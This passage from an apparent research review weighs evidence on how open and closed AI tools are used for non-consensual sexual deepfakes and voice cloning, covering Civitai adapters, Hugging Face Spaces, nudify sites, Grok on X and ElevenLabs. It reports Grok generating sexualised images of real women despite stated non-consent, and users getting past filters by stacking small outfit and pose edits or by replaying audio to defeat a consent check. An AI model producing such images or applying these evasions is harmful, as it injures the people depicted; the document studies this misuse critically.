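In the largest count, Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found that uploaders used this tag almost exclusively for photorealistic models of identifiable people. Between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. 80% of the models were tagged as adapters.

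The finding that 96% target women comes from a different sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names (Flux is a family of open image models first released in August 2024). They excluded the little-used models and sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand. Judging by names and descriptions, 2,081 were meant to depict a real person, and about nine in ten of those were on Civitai.

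For ethical reasons the researchers never ran the models, so it is uncertain how many people use them for sexual images. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models carried the tag "nude", though 14.5% carried "sexy". Uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual tags, because Civitai forbade suggestive depictions of real people. In practice the rule covered the sample pictures on the site, not what people could make with the file on their own computers. An adapter with non-sexual sample pictures may work just as well with a base model tuned for pornography.

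The 15 million downloads, an average of 433 per model, could have come from far fewer people, because one person can download many models. A collector who takes adapters of a hundred actresses adds a hundred downloads to the total. At an average of ten files per user, there would be about 1.5 million users, and at a hundred files, 150,000. Copying also adds downloads without adding users. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that when Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users saved over 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

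The number of models is also a poor count of victims. Among the sexual models shared on 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 864 adapters for particular people, almost all of them women, but only 492 different women. One reason for such duplicates is that an adapter generally works with only one base model, so enthusiasts have to make the same likenesses again when a new base model comes out. That may explain part of the jump in uploads that Hawkins and colleagues saw when Flux appeared. By December 2024 uploaders were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month, and 44% of Flux adapters on Civitai that month depicted real people.

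Counts of public adapters also miss most private individuals. Someone who trains an adapter on photographs of a colleague has little reason to publish it, and newer methods that work from one photograph don't need an adapter at all. The images on 4chan fit this explanation. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with many ready-made celebrity adapters, produced 36.4% of the sexual deepfake images on 4chan showing celebrities and 18.2% of those showing other people.

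The repository data clearly show that a small number of people supply models to other users. Only 2,804 users had uploaded a celebrity model, or about one for every 5,300 downloads. Half of them had shared a single model, while one had shared 975. The low figures for making an adapter (20 images and 15 minutes) come from uploaders' descriptions and a YouTube tutorial. Hawkins and colleagues did not test them, and some of the most popular models used around 200 images. Most users never have to make an adapter, though, because they can download one.

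### Paying someone to make the adapter

People who couldn't find the adapter they wanted on Civitai could post a "bounty", an offer of virtual currency for which other users competed. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for an adapter and 30% for finished images, so most requests were for a tool that could be used again. Requesters awarded the prize in 84% of cases.

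Buyers paid an average of $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for other requests, though some also paid privately. Both averages are far below the $87.50 average quoted for a custom video on MrDeepFakes, but a video is a different product from an adapter.

Ghosh and colleagues had a language model sort the requests by theme, then checked the possible deepfakes by hand. They confirmed 323 requests for a real person's likeness, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Only 24 were openly for adult content, which is probably an undercount. The researchers judged this mostly from the example pictures, but a buyer could attach an ordinary portrait and use the finished adapter for anything. When the example pictures were explicit, the language model refused to process them and sorted the request by its text alone.

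The bounties look like a minor route to sexual deepfakes. The deepfake requests came from a smaller number of people, a fifth of whom posted 56% of them. More than 34,000 celebrity models were already free on the same site, so most people had no need to order one.

### Which video models people use

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, asked which open video models people use for sexual content. They chose ten model families, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. For each family they counted search results on three adult and three general Reddit forums, and on Civitai together with a site that archives its models. The four families that stood out had these shares of the adult results:

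| Model family | Adult Reddit forums | Adult models on Civitai and the archive | Adult videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% | 62.0% | 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 45.5% | 7.8% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |

Wan ranks first for adult content on Civitai and second on Reddit. Part of its lead reflects its general popularity, since it also accounted for 90.6% of the non-adult videos on Civitai. The difference is clearer on Reddit, where Wan made up 40% of the adult results and 16% of the general ones.

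These are shares among ten open model families, so they can't show how much sexual video comes from closed models. A search result may also be a complaint about a model rather than a video made with it. Most adult video isn't a deepfake, and Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for adult content in general is also popular for sexual deepfakes.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* supports that assumption with evidence from the videos themselves. The researchers ran commercial detection software that estimates which model made an image, and took a majority vote over five frames of each video. Of 8,203 sexual videos posted on 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, the software attributed 66.5% to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. Some of these attributions will be wrong, but two quite different methods point to the same model.

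Few novices could run Wan 2.1 on their own computer, so most people who want such a video need to use somebody else's. The model needs a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, compared with 8 GB for SDXL. Much of one guide that circulated on 4chan was about cutting the wait for a clip from 50 minutes to five.

### Image tools that run in a browser

Hugging Face provides computing power as well as model files. Its "Spaces" are web pages where anyone can try a model for free without installing it. A Space built on an open model is therefore also a hosted service, and Hugging Face could filter or refuse the requests sent to it.

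Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested how far it does so, for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. They gathered the most popular Spaces across 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, in a letter to Hugging Face about the findings, put the number reviewed at nearly 500. Only 3% had any check on the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. (The review covered each Space's own code, so it would miss any filtering that Hugging Face applies elsewhere.)

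They then asked each of the nine models behind the top image-editing Spaces, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request, although Ding and colleagues cite WIRED reporting that users had got both to put women into bikinis.

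The third test measured demand. Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A second language model, whose labels they checked on a subset, classed 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture. Women were the target in 95% of those requests. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people pictured were real rather than AI-generated.

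Children were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 4.9% of all requests. A later technical note from the same organisation, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives a figure of up to 4.5% of all queries.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual, but repeat requests may have inflated it. They recorded nothing that would identify users, so one person could have made many of the requests. The error message also invited people to try again in different words, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch reworded requests. People who wanted a background removed probably gave up sooner than people whom ChatGPT had already refused, because they had more alternatives. The experiment is good evidence that people without technical skill find these pages and try to make sexual deepfakes with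 them, but it can't show how many people do so or what share of Hugging Face's users they are.

### Nudify websites

Nudify websites are even easier to use, and they advertise. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues studied 20 of them in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). They took names from charities' lists and "top ten" style articles, stopping when new articles listed no new sites. They then went through each site step by step as a customer would, but did not upload a picture because they thought it unethical to give such a business a real person's photograph. Their findings therefore cover what the sites advertise, and the actual results may be worse.

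Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in images of women. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, one swapped faces, and one passed the photograph to a human "expert" who used AI tools. Nine would also put the person into a sexual scene. Half mentioned that the user needed the subject's consent, but only seven did so outside the terms of service. Four sites let users start making images without an account. The lowest price was about six cents an image, a figure that *From Celebrities to Anyone* takes from this study.

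Other counts of these services are higher. Ding and Suresh identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs by spring 2025, and Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 websites by Indicator, a publication on digital deception. The differences may reflect growth, more thorough searching, or duplication, since several sites may share one model. Five of Gibson's 20 sites sold their best customers an API, which lets another program send pictures for processing. In an article for USENIX, the computing association that published the study, the researchers point out that a buyer can use an API to open their own nudify site.

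Traffic and revenue estimates give some idea of scale:

- In September 2023, 34 providers had more than 24 million unique visitors, according to Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks. This is the 2023 report by Lakatos that Kapoor and colleagues assessed.
- YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) takes the figure from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group.
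- The business as a whole is worth over $36 million, by Indicator's estimate.

A visitor may only be curious, may leave after seeing the prices, or may be counted by several sites, so the first two items measure how many people visited a nudify service, not how many used one. Revenue is better evidence of use, since people seldom pay for something they don't intend to try. But estimating the number of customers from revenue requires an average spend, which nobody has published. At $10 each, $36 million would mean 3.6 million customers, but at $100 it would mean only 360,000. App-store downloads are the least informative measure, because the Tech Transparency Project's total of 705 million, which Ding and colleagues quote, covers every download of apps that *can* undress people in pictures, whatever people installed them for.

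### What the services run on

Ding and colleagues, who combined more than a hundred sources into a map of 11 kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, knew of no study that had traced nudify apps to their underlying models. The sites say that they use generative AI but don't say which models. People often assume that these services run on open models, and Kamachee and colleagues draw the supply chain that way, with modified open models feeding "undressing applications".

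| Material or service | How researchers identified the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face | Looked up the model behind each Space | Nine models identified; seven undressed the test figure |
| 13,539 fully synthetic sexual images on 4chan | Detection software | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% |
| 8,203 sexual videos on 4chan | Detection software | Wan 66.5%, Hunyuan 7.3% |
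| 2,363 photographs on 4chan with the clothes edited out | Left out, because the software is unreliable on edited photographs | None identified |
| 20 nudify websites | Not attempted | None identified |

No commercial nudify website, then, has been shown to run on an open model. The attributions from 4chan don't fill this gap. Nudify sites typically produce edited photographs, the one kind of image the software couldn't handle. For fully synthetic images, the software can't distinguish an SDXL picture made at home from one bought from a website that runs SDXL.

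Most nudify websites probably use open models, though quite possibly a fair number don't. A nudify business needs a model that won't refuse its requests and that no supplier can switch off, and open models meet both needs for free. The big closed models mostly refuse, and training a good image model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. But the makers of DeepNude trained their own model in 2019, before any of the current open models existed, and a closed model with weak safeguards would also work.

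Researchers could learn more by sending a picture with an invented face to a sample of nudify sites and comparing the results with those of known open models. Bouchaud and Semenzin showed that an invented face is enough to test an undressing tool, which avoids the ethical objection to uploading a real one. Seized servers or evidence from lawsuits against the operators would be even more reliable.

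### How novices reach the models

Of the routes open to a person without skills, only downloading a model and running it is direct use of an open release.

Fewer people appear to take that direct route than the download figures suggest. Downloads of celebrity models averaged about 570,000 a month. Even if a different person had made each download, the 34 nudify providers would have matched that number in September 2023 if 2.4% of their visitors had made an image. Many downloaders take more than one file, so the share needed is lower. The comparison isn't exact, because people also use base models without an adapter and the two figures cover different periods. The gap between the two routes is smaller if only visitors are counted. Ghosh and colleagues put Civitai's visitors at 12 to 13 million a month in late 2024, but most of them presumably came for something other than deepfakes.

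Skilled people use open models to make images for many others, without any company in between. On the 4chan board that *From Celebrities to Anyone* studied, 61 named users posted a fifth of all the sexual deepfakes, and the busiest posted 780 in 41 days. The paper used face recognition to look for an image answering each of 16,876 requests, and found one for 22.6%. That is far above the 0.4% that Medeiros and colleagues reported for a different set of 4chan threads, probably largely because face matching catches images that nobody posted as a formal reply. It will also count some false successes, such as a picture of a popular actress that would have been posted anyway. Still, a person with no skill, no money and one photograph seems to have had roughly a one in five chance of getting a deepfake on that board.

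Freelancers do similar work for pay. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Of these, 82.8% included features that would allow deepfakes, and some sellers trained sexual adapters on request. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. More than half of the offers were aimed at customers on OnlyFans, so many buyers may want an invented character or a likeness of themselves. But the same skills and tools would work equally well on people who hadn't consented to being depicted.

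This evidence suggests that most novices use open models indirectly. On the assumptions above, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people handle the weights themselves, and a few thousand of them make the adapters that the others use. Everyone else gets a finished picture from a web page, a volunteer or a business. Records link Spaces to particular models, and good statistical evidence does the same for much of what volunteers post. The link is only inferred for businesses, which probably serve the most people.

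Nudify businesses also bring in people who weren't looking for a model. Many of the sites pay affiliates commissions of up to 50% to recruit customers, and Ding and colleagues describe journalists finding thousands of the sites' advertisements on Instagram. An open release may make a nudify service cheap to start, but it is the operator's advertising that gives the idea to a teenager with a classmate's photograph. Some of the sites now rent out their own systems, so the next operator may not need to download a model at all.

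## Open and closed systems compared

Nudify websites show that a closed tool isn't necessarily safe. An open model can also have some protection if its developer removes sexual pictures from the training data. In practice, open models tend to have weak safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open video models and found that the developers of only two reported filtering the data, one in a single sentence and the other by email. Because openness and weak safeguards occur together so often, a count of misuse by model can't show which of them is responsible.

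Four image generators help to separate the two, because each combines them differently.

| | Substantial safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, hosted service | DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Grok's image tools (2025 and 2026) |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2 (November 2022) | Stable Diffusion 1 (August 2022) |

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was the first system to turn a sentence into a roughly photorealistic picture with any consistency. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and filtered sexual material out of the training data. It blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people. Only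 OpenAI could see the requests, so some misuse may have gone unreported. But large-scale misuse would have left pictures on the forums that researchers studied, where they kept finding Stable Diffusion instead.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 with open weights four months after DALL-E 2. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images that anyone running the program could switch off. The training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web that included pornography and, as Thiel found, child abuse material. The model could therefore draw nudity without further training.

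Early misuse mostly involved celebrities, whose faces the model had already learned. That changed within weeks, when programmers adapted DreamBooth, a method from Google researchers that teaches a model one person's appearance from three to five photographs. Easier interfaces and models tuned for pornography followed. ActiveFence, a company that tracks online abuse, found that forum threads about making sexual deepfakes of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. (Kamachee and colleagues, who quote this figure, don't give the number of threads it started from.)

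DALL-E 2's users couldn't have done the same, because training a model on somebody's face requires access to the model. Even if OpenAI had removed every filter, its users still couldn't have built or shared an adapter. This part of the difference comes from openness itself, and the rest comes from the filters.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the users who stayed away

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the LAION-5B images it used to train Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained at once. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't generate sexual content, and another said it also handled celebrities and artists poorly. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 in December 2022, after finding that it had also removed many ordinary pictures of people.

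Kamachee and colleagues counted the models that Civitai's users had built and posted with each version. They report the number of sexual models and the ratio of sexual to other models. The third column below is calculated from those two figures.

| Base model | Sexual models | Other models (calculated) | Sexual models per other model | Search results for sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 0.49 | at least 179,345 |
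| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 0.69 | at least 300,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues call version 2 a notable success for data filtering, but allow that changes to the model's design or users' preferences may have contributed. The third column suggests that these other factors matter a great deal. Version 2 has about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer models of every other kind. Relative to total use, version 2 attracted sexual models at about two-fifths the rate of version 1. Most of the 200-fold gap exists because people rejected version 2 for all purposes.

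The filter may have contributed to that rejection, since a model that draws bodies badly is also worse for fashion and portraits. Version 2's new text encoder, the component that interprets the user's words, also recognised fewer famous names. Because the two changes arrived together, nobody can say how much each drove users away.

Those users went back to version 1, which they already had and which Stability AI couldn't recall, so the filter kept sexual material off one model but did little to reduce the total. The filter was also never seriously tested. People can train a filtered model to produce nudity if they have enough pictures and computing time, but hardly anyone had a reason to while an unfiltered version was free. Sexual use returned with SDXL, for which Stability AI appears to have gone back to unfiltered data, though the model's technical report doesn't discuss this.

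Wan, the video model that dominates adult content on Civitai, is also a reason for caution about filters. Alibaba reported that it had screened all of Wan's training data for sexual content. Either the screening was weak or users trained the ability back in, and Alibaba has published too little about its method for anyone to tell which.

### Grok's nine days

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has a closed image model. xAI also owns the social network X. In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). In December, it let people on X edit pictures by replying to a post with an instruction, and Grok published the altered picture in the same thread.

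Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a sexual deepfake previously took four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a single reply replaced all of these steps.

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

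Three organisations estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its earlier research on X, made the highest estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a sample that mostly predates the surge.

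| Count | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

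The New York Times figure of 1.8 million is safer to quote, because it is deliberately conservative and comes from a much larger sample. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position or covered in suggestive fluid. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children.

All three counts classify the images by what they show, and do not establish whether the people in them were real or had agreed. Many of the images are also not sexual deepfakes in the strict sense, which requires nudity or a sexual act. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts, so most users were probably not altering pictures of themselves.

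Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge. They compare this with MrDeepFakes, which had about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a still of someone in a bikini is much quicker to make than a pornographic video and generally less harmful. A count of the people targeted would be more useful, but nobody has published one for Grok.

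The technology can't be the main cause of the rise after 31 December, because people had already been using the editing tool. Millions of X users learned what the tool could do from Musk's post and the coverage of it, and they kept seeing examples in the public replies. In the earlier formula, ability was already high and willingness (or at least awareness) jumped. Use would probably have grown anyway because the tool was new, but not 14-fold in nine days.

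### After the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later it barred all users from using the account to edit real people into revealing clothing. X also blocked such images in places where they are illegal, DW reports.

Grok's public account then ignored most requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own website or app. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and Desmarais reports that the "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity.

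The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They often told it that the person pictured hadn't consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the fall could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request of the same kind.

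Fontana and colleagues have the best data on the following months. They sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and examined 50,041 in which it produced an image. A language model flagged suspected cases and a person checked each one. In 1,526 of these 50,041 conversations (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it. Excluding 57 users who said the picture was of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94%.

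Comparing that 3% with CCDH's 65% would greatly overstate the improvement, because CCDH counted any picture with revealing clothes, whatever the user had requested. Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed them, but the rate would be under 6% even if all of them were abusive. That low rate, the drop in volume, and the Reuters reporters' remark that the public flood had stopped make a large real decline in public images very likely. No comparable figures exist for what people made privately on the website and app, so some of the activity may have moved there.

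The remaining requests suggest how people got round the rules. Only 5.2% asked for swimwear, while 54.1% asked for some sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Three-quarters combined two or more kinds of change, like a shorter hem and a different pose. A filter that checks each request separately may pass several small edits that add up to a sexual image. Ding and colleagues note that people in Telegram groups also help one another use Grok for this purpose, so communities that teach misuse aren't limited to open tools.

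In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform.

### What openness adds

Large-scale misuse does not require open release. Grok, a closed service with weak safeguards, flooded X with abusive pictures in days, and its operator could have prevented this. The contrast with ChatGPT and Gemini, which are also closed and very widely used, suggests that safeguards explain much of the difference in misuse. Distribution also explains some of it. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that the scale was unprecedented because Grok, unlike other chatbots, could spread its pictures through X.

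The case also complicates the choice of baseline, because a baseline that includes hosted services can change quickly. In the first week of January 2026, an open image editor would have added almost nothing to people's ability to edit a photo to put a stranger in a bikini, because anyone with an X account could already do it for free. Two weeks later, the same editor would have added more.

Open release still makes two important differences. People can train an open model on a particular person and pass the result on, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1. A released model also cannot be withdrawn. X cut the number of public images within days by changing settings on its own computers, whereas Stability AI could only publish a safer version, and people did not switch to it.

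An operator can also see who is responsible. The 1,526 cases in Fontana and colleagues' sample came from 839 users. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 who asked more than once accounted for 56%. Suspending those accounts would have removed much of the problem with little effort, at least until their owners opened new ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model doesn't normally observe its use, although a company that hosts the model for others can. An open developer has to guard against misuse before publication, by filtering the data or training the model to resist later changes.

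An operator can do these things, but xAI did few of them before the outcry. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). By the last quarter, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X had filed three annual risk reports under EU law, and none assessed Grok.

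A hosted service at least gives regulators a company to pursue, but the legal process has been slow, whereas public anger forced the main changes within two weeks. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

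### Voice-cloning tools

Voice cloning also had open tools years before its best-known abuses. Google didn't release the system that Jia and colleagues described in 2018. The following year Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, rebuilt it from the paper for his master's thesis and published the code and trained weights as Real-Time-Voice-Cloning. The project became very popular on GitHub, but the cloned voices were rough, and according to its current page, many paid services sound better.

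Later open tools closed much of the gap. Tortoise, which James Betker released in 2022, produced far more natural speech, but slowly. In 2023 hobbyists began using two voice-conversion programs, so-vits-svc and RVC, largely to make songs in the voices of famous singers. Coqui's XTTS, from the same year, could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS can now.

Hosted services developed alongside the open tools. In 2017, Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, let people copy their own voices online but required them to read set sentences aloud, which made it harder to copy somebody else's voice. ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023 with more convincing voices and no such requirement.

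Within about a week, 4chan users were posting clips of celebrities appearing to say racist and violent things. In one, a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Motherboard, which broke the story, linked the clips to ElevenLabs because a 4chan post that collected many of them also pointed to the company's website. ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and said it could trace any clip to the account that made it. It then restricted cloning to paying customers. The 4chan post and the company's response are good evidence that ElevenLabs was the main tool, though not that people used it for every clip.

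People who wanted to make such clips could have used Real-Time-Voice-Cloning during the previous three and a half years. The surge came when a hosted service offered better voices and needed no installation, much as FakeApp brought in people who had been unable to use the original face-swap script.

### Which tool made the fake

The identification is firmer for the robocall of January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November. Both forensic evidence and a confession support it, which is rare in this field. Pindrop, a company that sells voice security, cleaned up the recording, compared it with the output of more than 120 speech systems, and found a match with ElevenLabs at over 99% likelihood. A month later Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs in less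 than 20 minutes for a dollar. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 for the job and later admitted to arranging the calls.

For most incidents, there is no evidence of which program was used. In 2019 fraudsters reportedly used a cloned voice to defraud a British energy company of €220,000, and in 2023 a fake recording of a party leader circulated two days before Slovakia's election. Nobody has publicly established which program made either fake.

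A list of incidents with known tools will overstate the share of misuse that comes from companies like ElevenLabs. The operator of a hosted tool has payment records and logs and can confirm that a clip is its own, whereas the developer of an open program has no record of its use. Forensic comparison reduces this bias because analysts can include open systems in their collections, but someone has to consider a recording worth analysing, and few victims of ordinary telephone scams have a recording.

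### Checks on consent

A hosted voice service can require proof that the speaker consents, but several tests suggest that most require little. In May 2024 CCDH tried to clone the voices of eight politicians on six services and got convincing clips in 193 of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs did better than the others because it had begun blocking prominent American and British politicians, but it still allowed cloning of politicians from the EU.

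No such list protects private individuals. On the four services that Consumer Reports faulted in 2025, users only had to tick a box. Descript, which had bought Lyrebird, asked the speaker to read a statement of consent aloud. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got past that by playing existing audio through a computer's speakers.

The latest test, in the Consumer Federation of America's 2026 draft complaint, shows that unauthorised cloning was still easy on at least one commercial service three years after the ElevenLabs episode. The test covers only one company, so it can't show whether the whole market has improved since 2025.

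Reading a statement aloud is a stronger check than ticking a box, because an impostor would need a recording of the target saying those particular words. But an impostor could make that recording with another voice-cloning tool, so the check mainly stops people who don't have one, and it becomes less useful as open tools improve.

Resemble AI runs a hosted voice-cloning service and has also released an open model, Chatterbox. The company can require a live recording before the hosted service clones a voice. It can't impose that check on people who run Chatterbox themselves, and relies instead on an inaudible watermark in the output, which a user who controls the code can leave out.

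### Quality, price, publicity and date

These systems differ in more than openness and safeguards, and because the comparison includes only one system of each kind, a single unusual feature could distort the result.

Differences in output quality affect some of these comparisons more than others. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 appeared four months apart and could both produce photorealistic pictures, so their difference in misuse is hard to attribute to quality. Grok came three years later and could edit a photograph from one sentence much better than either of them. For voices, quality probably explains much of why abuse surged with ElevenLabs rather than with Real-Time-Voice-Cloning. It would explain less today, since Müller and Choong's listeners found fakes from the main kind of open model only slightly easier to detect than commercial ones.

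Price seems to deter casual users. The number of images on X fell sharply once people had to pay, though some may have stopped because paying also identified them. A price does little to stop anyone with a definite purpose. ElevenLabs already charged for voice cloning when Carpenter spent a dollar to make the Biden recording.

Publicity is the biggest confounder in the Grok case, because the surge followed a post by the network's owner. A less famous service with equally weak safeguards would have attracted far fewer people. The date is another confounder, because by 2026, unlike in 2022, many people had heard of nudify apps and knew what to ask for.

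Comparing Grok before and after the restrictions of January 2026 avoids most of these problems. The model and the network stayed much the same, and public output fell within days. Some of the fall must be due to fading interest, and X introduced the payment requirement and the ban on revealing edits only a week apart, so their effects are hard to separate. Even so, this is better evidence that safeguards matter than any comparison between two different products. A similar test isn't possible with open models, because their makers can't add restrictions to copies people already have.

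## Surveys, reports and crime records: who misuses these tools and against whom

In the summer of 2019, Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake-detection software, tried to count the deepfake videos on the public web. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reports 14,678, up from 7,964 seven months earlier. Of the 14,678, 96% were pornographic.

### Famous women in the 2019 audit

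On the five largest sites for deepfake pornography, all the people the researchers identified were women, and 99% of them worked in entertainment. A quarter were South Korean pop singers. In non-pornographic deepfakes on 14 YouTube channels, 61% of the people were men and 12% were politicians.

The 99% figure partly reflects how the researchers identified people. They took names from video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers notable people and has no entry for somebody's classmate. A video that a man made of his former girlfriend and sent only to a few friends would not have been on the sites. Early press reports of people using FakeApp on classmates and ex-partners suggest that deepfakes of private individuals already existed.

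Still, celebrities were probably the main targets in 2019. The software needed hundreds or thousands of pictures, as To Vima notes, and few private individuals had that many online.

The audit also contains an early sign that many more people would use these tools if they were easier to use. Thirteen forums that taught people to make deepfakes had a total of 95,791 members, counting people once for each forum they joined. DeepNude, the one-click nudify app, had 95,464 active users in June 2019, although its website opened only on the 23rd of that month. Its makers gave that figure in an advertisement offering the business for sale for $30,000, so they had a reason to exaggerate. If that figure is roughly right, the app gained nearly as many users in about a week as the forums had gained members in 20 months.

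### What adults say they have done

Surveys can reach people who never post anything in public, but small changes in wording produce very different answers. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports on a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Eight per cent said someone had digitally altered a picture to show them nude or in a sexual way. When follow-up questions narrowed this to deepfake videos, the figure was 1.2%. The broad question includes pictures edited in Photoshop, and the narrow one leaves out still pictures, the main output of nudify apps. The true figure for sexual deepfakes in 2023 was probably between the two.

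Two other surveys asked people about their own behaviour. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites the older one, which some of the same researchers published in 2022. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the newer one, also by Umbach and Henry with other colleagues. All the figures below combine making, sharing and threatening to share an image.

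| Survey | People asked | What counted | Victims | Perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022, cited by Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Any digitally altered nude or sexual image | Over 14% | About 8% |
| Umbach and colleagues, mid-2023 | 16,693 in ten countries | Deepfake pornography, video only | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Published in 2026, reported by Hedrih | 7,231 in Australia, the UK and the US | Sexual images made or altered with AI | No figure | 3.2% |

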